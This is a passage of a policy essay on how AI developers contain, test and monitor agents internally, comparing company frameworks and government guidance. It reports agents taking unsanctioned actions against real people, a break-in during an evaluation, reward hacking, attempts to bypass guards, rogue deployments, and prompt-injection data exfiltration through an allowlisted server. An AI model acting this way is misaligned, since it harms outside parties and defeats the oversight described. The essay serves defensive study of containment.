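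The next question was how much safety testing the companies required before broad internal use. One company had no formal requirements, and another said it made the same effort as for external release. OpenAI referred to its published safety framework, which requires additional safeguards during development for models at or near the "Critical" level of capability. It added that it had no models at that level, but didn't specify what it required for the models it had.

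The institute also asked about particular safeguards. One company said it filtered dangerous requests and restricted access to versions without safeguards. Another restricted access in the same way and kept logs of all internal use for at least 30 days. OpenAI repeated its earlier answer. A fourth company described its approach as "nuanced" and "rigorous" without saying which safeguards it required.

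Nobody checked these answers, so they are evidence of what companies were willing to say. The admissions are the most believable part, because a company gains nothing by falsely reporting that it has no formal requirements. The favourable answers are harder to interpret. Two companies could each make "the same effort" for internal and external use, but one could make far more effort than the other. The survey also let each company decide what counted as "broad" deployment. It is now a year old, and Anthropic first conducted a 24-hour review before internal use a few months after the survey.

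### Telling a test from internal use

The main difficulty with this view is that testing a model inside a company looks a lot like using it there, since in both cases staff run an unreleased model on company computers. Delaney and colleagues don't separate the two when they write that companies deploy models internally "for weeks or months of safety testing, evaluation, and iteration". Their usual examples, the six months for GPT-4 and the six weeks for Mythos Preview, also included both testing and work.

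The definition that Stix and colleagues use is too broad to separate testing from deployment. It covers any system that people in the company can access, so it includes both copies in the running example, the one writing code for staff and the one attempting a network-attack exercise. It is also too narrow in one respect, because it applies only to systems available "exclusively" inside the company. Charnock and colleagues rejected it because it leaves out released models that the company also uses for important internal work.

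Another approach is to draw the line by scale. METR writes of "widespread" internal use, the Future of Life Institute of "broad" deployment, and the California legislators of "extensive" use. By this standard, the exercise copy would not count as deployed. The coding copy would if hundreds of engineers used it, but perhaps not if only five did. The number of users is a reasonable guide to the risk of misuse by employees but a poor guide to what the model itself might do, since one agent that can change the company's training code is more dangerous than a thousand copies drafting emails.

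A line based on purpose would be easy to write into law. Under both state laws, giving an outside organisation access to a model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it does not count as deployment. Legislators could apply the same test to a company's own staff. The test gives a clear result for the exercise copy, which exists to produce a score, and for the coding copy, which exists to write code. The result is less clear when one activity has two purposes, as with the software migrations during Fable 5.2's prerelease testing. The company itself would also decide which purpose was primary.

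Charnock and colleagues look instead at what the model is doing, and count it as internally deployed if it performs "privileged tasks", which shape the company's research or core systems. These include AI research, generating training data, safety research and maintaining important infrastructure. They also include evaluating models, which covers designing or grading tests but not taking them. On this criterion, the coding copy counts if it works on the training system, but not if it maintains the booking page for meeting rooms. The exercise copy doesn't count. One weakness is that the criterion excludes an agent running the company's payroll, which could do considerable damage.

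Delaney and colleagues' rule about which systems need a report, however, would cover the exercise copy even though it does no useful work. The copy's safeguards are off, which makes it riskier than the released models, so the developer would have to include it. The rule may be sensible for reports, but it doesn't separate testing from use.

Kwon and Casper suggest asking whether the organisation relies on the system's work, which is probably the most workable criterion. Suppose testers give a model real programming tasks from the company's own codebase, as Delaney and colleagues recommend. If the testers grade the code and delete it, they have run a test, but if an engineer adds the code to the product, the company has started using the model, even if its schedule still lists that week as testing. An auditor could often check this, because software companies normally keep a record of every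 change to their code.

However, whether a company relies on a model's output has little to do with how much damage the model can do during a test. Some tests of a company's security controls require giving the model the same access it would have at work, so it could delete files or leak data even if nobody kept anything it produced. The exercise copy is clearly a test by the reliance criterion, because the company wants only its score, and it would still be one if somebody gave its sandbox an open internet connection.

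## The view that the boundary depends on what a system can reach

On the third view, the boundary depends on how much a system could affect while it runs, and it matters little whether a company calls that a test, internal use or a product. How much the system could affect depends on its network connections, tools, permissions and credentials (the passwords and keys that let it into other systems). People who hold this view would set precautions based on these factors and on whether the safeguards are on.

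Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, applies this reasoning to the company's own agents. It splits risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, which it calls the "blast radius". Better training has made failures less likely, but the possible damage keeps growing as agents get more access. The engineers write that a year earlier they would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by May 2026 that level of access was routine.

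In a sealed sandbox, the copy attempting the network-attack exercise could damage little except its own files, even with its safeguards off. The copy writing code for staff might be able to stop a service the whole company relies on. On this view, the coding copy needs tighter precautions, even though its work is ordinary and seems harmless.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, explains in its *Agent Security RFI* how agents differ from older software. A conventional program carries out instructions fixed in advance, while an agent chooses its own actions, so an organisation must also trust the agent's judgement. Supporters of the reach view want to rely on that judgement as little as possible, so they would give the agent access to fewer things it could misuse.

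The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, along with over 400 colleagues, want something similar. They believe developers should by default deny internet access to any model capable of hacking (Kervin, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, October 2026). Their rule depends on a model's ability as well as its connection, and it probably has to, because a stronger agent may get into a server that would keep out a weaker one using the same connection.

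### The Australian guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. The guidance is mainly for senior leaders who authorise tests, such as chief information security officers. It covers tests of a model's abilities in cyberattack and defence, and tests that an organisation runs before building AI into its own defences.

Under ASD's definition, a test is higher risk if the system either has access to things such as tools and networks or has reduced safeguards. The exercise copy therefore counts as higher risk even in a sandbox with no connections. The definition is a sensible starting point for caution, but it puts nearly every serious cyber test in one category, so testers still have to decide how much more care to take when the system has an internet connection.

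Much of the advice concerns the testing harness, which ASD defines as the controls, tools, monitoring, workflows and infrastructure that testers use to manage, constrain, observe and evaluate an agent. Elsewhere, ASD uses "harness" for the software around a model that makes it more capable by letting it plan, use tools and coordinate with other agents. One piece of software may do both jobs, so a team that improves its harness to get better scores may also change what the agent can reach.

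ASD's first key action is threat modelling, which means working out in advance how things could go wrong. ASD asks security teams, who usually imagine an outsider trying to get in, to consider how the agent itself could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. For the exercise copy, staff would go through everything they had given it, including the approved download server, and ask what a skilled attacker would do with each item.

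The next measure is to limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. An agent gains little by copying a key somewhere if the key expires when the run ends. The key still works during the run, so its permissions matter as much as its lifetime. Anthropic goes further in Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, by keeping the user's own credentials outside the agent's isolated environment, which receives only a limited token for that session.

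ASD also tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test. An untested procedure may halt the model but leave its programs running, and even a good one has no effect until someone uses it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute contained the UK incident in July within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had already acted against real people and organisations by then.

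The last key action is to fix vulnerabilities and apply the lessons of earlier incidents to later tests. Throughout, ASD cautions against relying solely on prompts or built-in safeguards. Prompting an agent to stay within its assigned targets is worthwhile, but it doesn't remove the agent's ability to go elsewhere. Built-in safeguards are even less useful in a capability test, because testers have often switched them off.

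They also have limits when they are on. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. ASD considers this impossible to fix, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. One of Anthropic's automatic checks misses about 17% of the actions in which a coding agent oversteps its instructions. In an internal Anthropic exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving the agent harmful instructions, and it carried them out in 24 of 25 attempts. The engineers concluded that only limits on the agent's surroundings would have helped, because the request appeared to come from a legitimate user.

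### When a test touches a live system

ASD says that the guidance does not cover securing the production environments (systems in everyday use) where agents operate. This is reasonable, since ASD and its partners cover agents in use in separate guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also publishes.

The division is harder to maintain when a test deliberately involves a live system. Suppose a bank wants to know whether an agent can help defend its network. It might start with a copy of the network, but it will probably try the agent on the real one eventually, perhaps with read-only access. The bank is still testing, and ASD expressly includes tests for integration into cyber defence. But the agent is now operating in production, so the bank needs both sets of guidance.

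An accidental connection is worse. If the exercise copy reaches a stranger's server during a test, that server is still a production system for its owner. On the reach view, and arguably on ASD's own reasoning about networks and credentials, the exclusion should be read as a guide to which manual organisations should consult first, and it doesn't excuse testers from protecting live systems that the agent might reach.

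### Canada's recommendations

Canadian guidance took a broader approach. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, a government body that advises AI developers and users, published the guidance, which was written by researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research organisation. The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes its subject as keeping agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks. Kervin (2026), in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*, reported on 4 December that the recommendations cover restricting agents' access and limiting the damage if something goes wrong.

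Both governments therefore want organisations to restrict what an agent can access and to prepare for those restrictions to fail. They differ in how they assess risk. ASD names features that make a test higher risk, while the Canadian researchers offer a playbook that each organisation can adapt to its own level of risk. This flexibility is useful because agents are now used outside laboratories, and a hospital and an AI developer could both follow the playbook. The drawback is that an organisation keen to run a test also judges how risky it is.

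The Canadian aim also refers to the agent's task. An agent can cause harm beyond its task without leaving its permitted area, for example by wrecking files in a folder it was allowed to edit. Its reach limits how bad such a mistake can be, but knowing its reach isn't enough to judge whether it used its access correctly.

### Four ways to connect the same test

The exercise copy has so far been able to download software from one approved server. Its testers could have given it less access, or much more.

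Testers could give the agent no network access, apart from the connection it usually still needs to the model that directs it. The practice targets would then be inside the sandbox with the agent, in a cyber range (a simulated computer network built for testing attack skills). AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a common arrangement in which the actions a model takes with its tools run inside the sandbox. If the arrangement works, the agent can damage little beyond the range and its own files.

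Testers could still measure whether the agent can use the installed programs to find and exploit weaknesses. They couldn't measure how well it looks up newly published flaws or finds a program it needs. A low score would also be hard to interpret, since the agent might have failed because it lacked a standard tool. The team running the test could reasonably approve this configuration itself, as long as someone outside the team had checked that the sandbox was sealed.

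A local copy of the necessary software solves part of the problem. Staff download the programs beforehand, check them and put them inside the sandbox. The agent's reach hardly changes if it can read the copy but not alter it, and if no other team uses the same copy. Testers can then measure most of what a skilled attacker does with standard tools, but not what the agent would do with a program that nobody thought to include. A security reviewer should approve the contents and any additions. The reviewer should also check that the copy doesn't fetch missing programs from the internet on request, because that would make it a live connection.

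The running example has used an allowlist, which names the only network destinations a system may contact. The agent can choose its own programs and get current versions, so testers learn more about how it plans and adapts. But the agent can also affect the approved server and possibly the server's other users. Someone outside the test team should approve each destination for a stated purpose and a limited time, and somebody should watch the connection while the test runs. If another organisation owns the server, the testers need to know that it permits this kind of use.

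With access to the open internet, the agent could affect almost anyone. AISI deliberately allowed such access in its July test, with some safety filters off, and in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI stressed, in a statement quoted by CyberScoop, that no model had escaped from a sandbox. The problem was how the agents used the internet access they had been given.

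Open access lets testers observe an agent doing research and improvising as a real attacker would, although people dispute how much of this realism a test needs. It can also spoil a result, because the agent may find the answer online without demonstrating the skill. A senior executive should approve open access, and only after the test team has explained why narrower access won't do. The team should have written limits on targets, live monitoring, and a person with the authority to stop the run. Even with these safeguards, the executive can't accept risks on behalf of people outside the company whose servers the agent might find.

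These approvals apply to the configuration as a whole, before the run starts. Anthropic found that when its coding agent asked users to approve individual actions, they approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention the more they saw. Adding a sandbox that let the agent work freely within fixed limits cut the number of requests by 84%, so people can save their attention for unusual decisions. That fits ASD's advice, reported in GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, to require human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

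### Why an approved connection reaches further than the list

An allowlist with one entry can be less safe than it looks, because it restricts which address an agent can contact but not what the agent can do there. The service at that address may accept files as well as supply them, hold accounts for thousands of customers, or contact other systems. Unless somebody blocks those functions separately, the agent may be able to use them all.

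Anthropic's Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic's own servers, so they were on its allowlist. An outside party reported that an attacker could get the agent to send a user's files to the attacker's account on those servers. The filter allowed this because it checked only whether the destination was on the list. Anthropic's engineers write that the sandbox "worked perfectly", but the data still left. Anthropic changed the filter so that it also checks whose session a request belongs to. Its engineers now suggest thinking of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because adding a destination gives the agent access to everything the destination can do.

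A permitted service can also connect agents to each other. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes how the one outside connection that OpenAI allowed its agents became both a way onto the internet and a shared message board. Someone assessing each agent separately could easily miss its potential use as a message board. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises organisations to consider what harm their agents could do collectively with the actions available to them.

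*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which analyses incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, treats containment as a rule that the whole system must enforce continuously, rather than as a closed room around the agent. Under this rule, nothing crosses the authorised boundary unless something independent of the agent has approved it. The rule must also cover supporting services, including a download server that nobody thought of as part of the boundary.

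### Estimating reach in advance

Critics can fairly ask whether anyone knows before a test what a system can reach, since experienced engineers can misjudge a single permitted address. AISI found its own environment harder to assess than it expected. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes how AISI researchers asked an agent in a sandbox to find out as much as it could about where it was. They began by blocking outside network access, apart from an internal connection to language models. The agent identified the institute, worked out a staff member's full name and pieced together a timeline of research projects. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

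The researchers had told the agent to look around, and learning about an environment is different from affecting it. But if they didn't know what the agent could learn from the sandbox, they may not have known everything it could do there either. AISI adds that many of its tests need outside services it doesn't control. Such services can change after approval, as Anthropic warns about remote tools, so a correct assessment of what a system can reach may later become wrong.

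One reply is to test the containment before testing the model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that specialists take the place of the agent's model and try to break out of its restrictions. This should find many mistakes, but the specialists' failure to get out doesn't show that a more capable agent would fail. Barnett and Thiergart identified the same weakness in capability tests.

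A better reply is that testers don't need to know a system's exact reach, because they can remove connections whose effects they can't describe. They can be much more confident about a missing connection than about a filter on an existing one, which is a good reason to prefer a local copy to an allowlist when either would suffice for the test. Testers should also reassess an old configuration before using it with a more capable model. Anthropic's engineers note that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

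### Agents that need access to be useful

Another objection is that almost every useful agent has some reach. An agent that can't open a file, send a message or change code is of little use. If any reach at all counted as deployment, nearly every realistic test would be deployment, and the distinction would be useless.

Supporters can answer that precautions should increase gradually. OpenAI advises companies to apply stronger controls as an agent's potential impact increases, and to consider where the agent runs and what it can access. ASD (2026) similarly recommends increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. Small differences in permissions can matter a great deal. In Anthropic's example, a company can use an agent far more widely if the agent can only read a database than if it can also change a live one.

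Scaling requirements with reach works well for precautions but badly for law, because a statute needs to specify when a company must file a report, and a sliding scale doesn't. Lists of tools and permissions can also understate the effect a system has through people. A chatbot with no tools and a hundred million users might look harmless on such a list, yet it could give dangerous advice to more people than any test agent will contact. Public release therefore remains a reasonable trigger for some duties, even for someone who thinks reach should govern how a test is run.

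### What containment leaves hidden

Containment can also prevent harm without revealing that an agent tried to cause it. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do, and that people can't contain or control what they can't see.

An experiment in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) shows the difference between agents that don't attempt prohibited actions and agents that are stopped from completing them. Agents broke no rules in 384 runs with written rules in their prompt, or in 384 runs with a software guard that checked their actions. Counting only broken rules would miss that the agents with written rules never attempted a prohibited action, while agents under the guard attempted one in 51 of their 384 runs and were stopped every time.

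The written rules look better on these figures, but this is only weak evidence against ASD's warning about prompts. If agents had a 0.5% chance of breaking the rules in each run, 384 independent runs would still all be clean about 15% of the time. Over 10,000 runs, the same rate would mean about 50 violations with nothing to stop them. In 44 of the 51 runs in which the guard blocked something, the agent still finished its task within the rules.

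A guard can also produce evidence by recording what it blocks. A developer would learn from those 51 runs that the model is willing to attempt prohibited actions, and should want to know that before giving it more access. Guards vary in quality, however. Under another guard in the same study, agents attempted prohibited actions in 46 runs and succeeded in 22, in some cases after the guard had blocked an earlier attempt.

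Isolation can even make monitoring harder. When Anthropic put Cowork in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer within the user's computer, customers' security software could no longer see what the agent was doing. Anthropic let administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but its engineers admit that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Testers have an advantage because they build the environment and can put monitoring inside it from the start. ASD includes monitoring in its definition of a testing harness, and AISI added real-time monitoring before it resumed its highest-risk tests. A record of blocked connections would still not reveal an agent that cheats on its exercise without trying to leave the sandbox, so somebody also has to examine what the agent does inside.

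## The view that risk should be assessed throughout development

The fourth view is that developers should assess a system's risk repeatedly, from training onwards, rather than look for the right line between testing and deployment. Its supporters consider a release or a new internet connection a good reason to reassess the system, but they don't think the risk begins there.

Supporters of this view argue, in part, that systems keep changing after a test. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company adjusts daily. Problems can also appear well before release, as when Mythos Preview began learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks. A check just before release would have caught this much later, if at all.

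OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve hard, open-ended problems but also gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to write new evaluations. The company found out what to test for by watching the model work, and it is hard to see how it could have written those tests before giving staff access, as someone who favours drawing the line at internal use might say it should have.

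A pre-release evaluation usually covers one model, but a company's human and automated monitoring and its security for model weights protect all the models it runs. If these safeguards are weak, a good result for one model is not very reassuring.

Dividing activities into categories can also leave gaps in monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, because it considered these the riskiest activities. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during an evaluation. OpenAI now requires the same monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations whenever a sufficiently capable model uses tools.

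### What triggers an assessment

A company might assess a model before releasing it, once staff have started using it, when it has become more capable, or after enough time has passed. The leading developers combine these triggers differently in their voluntary safety frameworks.

Anthropic uses all of them. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company promises to "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months", whether or not it has released anything. Each report must include capability and alignment evaluations for every publicly deployed model and for some internal ones. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has analysed. For internal models, the deadline is "within 30 days of determining that we have an internally deployed model" with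 significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research.

Because the rule uses the word "determining", the 30 days start when the company makes its own judgement, so a slow judgement means a later deadline. If this rule had applied to Mythos Preview and Anthropic had made its determination on 24 February, when staff got the model, the analysis would have been due by 26 March, 12 days before the public announcement.

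The policy's four main sections also do not define "deployed". Anthropic specifies that models it deploys internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" always count as risky enough to include in a Risk Report, but it does not explain when internal testing becomes deployment. If Anthropic considered a model to be still in testing, the 30 days might never start.

The rule's point of comparison has also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research organisation, the February version covered internal models that posed significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. The July version compares internal models with the models in an earlier Risk Report, some of which may also be internal. Once a report has covered a risky internal model, the rule applies to that model's successor only if the successor is significantly riskier.

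OpenAI relies more on capability. The latest version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May that it was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Of the framework's two main capability levels, "High" requires safeguards before deployment, and "Critical" requires them during development too. According to a 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework probably also requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI deploys a model with High hacking ability on a large scale internally. OpenAI also promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release".

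In August 2026, tests of Astra, an unreleased model, led OpenAI to announce in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the company tightened security around the model and began monitoring all use of it with tools. The 2025 commentary had pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to a Critical result, so the company seems to have settled much of that response after the Astra tests.

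In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company was still developing a framework to put this into practice, and described full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework also relies on capability. When a model reaches the company's "alert thresholds", internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. This process sets out how staff should respond to a worrying test result, but not when they should run the test.

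### The UK institute's October statement

AISI became known for testing models before release, but in its statement of 12 October 2026, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, it writes that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The statement followed the Prime Minister's commitment in September to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

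AISI sets out the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes them as guidance on gaps in training and evaluation. AISI wants to develop them with companies as best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and it is not asking for the power to impose them. Starting with voluntary practices is sensible if nobody yet knows which controls work, but it also means that developers can, for now, ignore any practice they dislike.

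OpenAI's August changes are an example of controls that operate during development. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

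### METR's review of four companies

METR tried out a company-wide review in early 2026. Until then, its evaluation reports had mostly dealt with named models, such as GPT-5 or Claude 3.7. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks from agents they were using internally between 16 February and 16 March, and METR published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for nearly three weeks of that period, which ended three weeks before the company announced the model.

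Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests, published system cards and the results of a red-teaming exercise at Anthropic. It wrote a private report for each company, agreed what non-public information it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

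METR mainly asked whether a company's own agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but not the means to make one highly robust against a company's efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

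Nobody decides to begin a rogue deployment, which makes it unlike any kind of deployment in the laws and company policies. A rule that applies when a company chooses to deploy a model therefore does not cover it. This is perhaps the best reason for METR's recommendation that outside organisations periodically assess internal AI use across the industry, on a schedule that does not depend on releases. Assessors reviewing a whole company can check whether anyone would notice a group of unauthorised agents, whichever model the agents were running on.

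The conclusion is cautious, and "plausibly" covers a wide range of probabilities. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell whose safeguards were weakest, which a regulator or a customer choosing between the companies would need to know.

Periodic reviews can miss things too. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, its second exercise ran from August to October, so the Hugging Face break-in in July fell between the first and second exercises. Reviews also take time to write. In May, METR (2026) published its review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which covered the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month earlier.

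### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work continuously inside a company could fill those gaps. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. They would also help assess both its training process and its finished models.

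Anthropic explained the arrangement the next month in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had given this access to a team from METR, whose role it compared to that of examiners who work inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

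OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

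METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in early November, covered how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, which went beyond the narrow redactions it had described in October. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster.

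That reason may well be good, since publishing how to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement, because they can't check how it got from the evidence to the conclusions. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This helps readers see how much they are taking on trust.

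### Rigour against security

Giving evaluators more access is likely to improve their tests, but it also increases what they could leak. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) examine this trade-off for access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

With "black-box" access, evaluators can prompt the model and read its output. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With "white-box" access, evaluators can inspect all of the internal workings and train the model further. Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability. More time also helps them avoid false alarms, because they can repeat a test that seemed to show danger and check whether the result was a fluke.

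Evaluators have often had little time to test a model. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A longer evaluation takes more of the developer's staff time and may disrupt its release schedule. An embedded team has an advantage because it can continue its work after the release date.

Deeper access carries fairly specific risks. Someone with grey-box access may be able to work out confidential details of a model's design. An evaluator who can train the model further, or study its safety filters, learns things that would help an attacker. A dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to carry out a cyberattack. People who review several companies might also accidentally pass knowledge from one to another. That risk has become more relevant since January, as METR now has people working with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

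Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these dangers with measures used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, separation of duties and rooms where reviewers read documents on site. They recommend more access for bigger changes to a model. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capability might justify white-box access.

Their argument from voluntary evaluations is weaker. They suggest that the benefits of expanding access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside evaluations. But volunteering shows only that companies are content with the access they already give, and is little evidence of whether they would gain from giving more.

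### What continual assessment costs

All this would require staff time and computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though this varies widely between tasks. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research systems, and a significant number of other jobs were still on hold when it reported this in August. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that frequent audits keep assurance up to date but create friction for development and safety teams.

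Deadlines can make evaluations worse. An early version of Anthropic's policy required them every three months. Anthropic's history of the policy (2026) reports that the company once finished three days late because staff were improving the tests. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A careful test that is three days late is more useful than a poor one on time, though critics could see the extension as a company relaxing its own rule after breaking it.

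Supporters can reply that a company-wide review does not require a full evaluation of every version. METR looked at each company's most capable models and the safeguards around them, but not the many snapshots that developers train and discard. Anthropic likewise suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, which would reduce the burden on research.

Assessing risk more often can also add risk, because it can mean more tests with safeguards off. A developer that ran its network-attack exercise every month would learn more than one that ran it once before release, but it would also have 12 chances a year to make a mistake with the sandbox. Supporters of this view therefore need the precautions of the reach view. They could also use safer methods for many of the checks, such as reading logs of ordinary internal use.

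### Companies can still say no

Nearly all of these arrangements depend on the companies' consent. AISI has no legal power to make a developer share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that AISI relies on the goodwill of the frontier labs. In METR's first company-wide review, any participant that had not yet approved the use of its non-public information could withdraw without METR telling the public.

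METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its work. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

Gyges (2026) goes much further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written in September, before the embedded team started. Gyges argued that METR lacked the independence and staff to act as a check on Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant in a similar position would probably have to step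 aside.

Existing policies address some conflicts of interest. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to their models. Anthropic's policy also bars people from reviewing its Risk Reports if they have a financial interest in the company or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. Friendships and shared offices are harder to rule out in a small field, where the people who understand frontier models best have often worked with the people who build them.

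The point about authority is stronger. Public commitments make it more embarrassing for Anthropic or OpenAI to send evaluators away, and the companies had no right to approve METR's first industry-wide report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But embarrassment is weak protection for an evaluator whose findings would cost a company billions. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models as a gap in UK policy. Such powers would prevent a company from ending an inconvenient assessment by withdrawing its consent, though they would not make evaluators more skilled.

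### Deciding when to stop

Continual assessment may not force anyone to decide whether a model is safe enough, as a release does. A company could keep reporting a growing risk without ever having to stop development.

The natural reply is to require a decision at several stages. OpenAI's proposal for safety documents before a training run continues and its 30-minute rule for serious alerts are two ways to do this. In August the company also showed that it can hold back work in the middle of development, by keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones. It said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, but did not say how much would be enough.

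Anthropic has moved away from a fixed stopping point. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. In the current version, Anthropic says that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Each Risk Report must therefore explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify their risks, and the chief executive and another senior officer make the final decision. An outside reviewer can publicly disagree with them but can't overrule them.

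The Commons committee also lists the lack of a "power to stop" as a gap in UK policy. A government with that power would still have to decide when to use it. Developers could help by stating before each stage which results would make them halt, because people find it easier to explain away a bad result after they have seen it.

### What the two copies can reveal about each other

Under this view, if the exercise copy in the running example tries to use the approved download server for something other than downloading, the engineers who gave the coding copy access to company systems should hear about it that day, because both copies are the same model. If the company treats testing and internal use as separate activities, the test team might only record the attempt as a test result.

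The coding copy may also help write the software that confines or grades the exercise copy. An ordinary pre-release evaluation would probably miss this, because it covers what the model can do rather than who built the test. An outside team reviewing the whole company is more likely to notice it, particularly if the team can read the records of code changes.

The company's written rules would still treat the copies differently. Under Anthropic's policy, the coding copy could start the 30-day deadline, but the exercise copy probably couldn't, because it is only being tested. Under OpenAI's August rules, the exercise copy is using tools in an evaluation, so it would need the new monitoring if the model were at least as capable as Sol. Those rules would cover all of the coding copy's tool use only if the model were Astra, although OpenAI already had some monitoring for internal coding agents.

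To decide whether to leave the connection to the download server open on the day of the exercise, the test team still needs to know what an agent could do through the server and whether the sandbox will contain the agent if it tries.

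## Does technical isolation hold?

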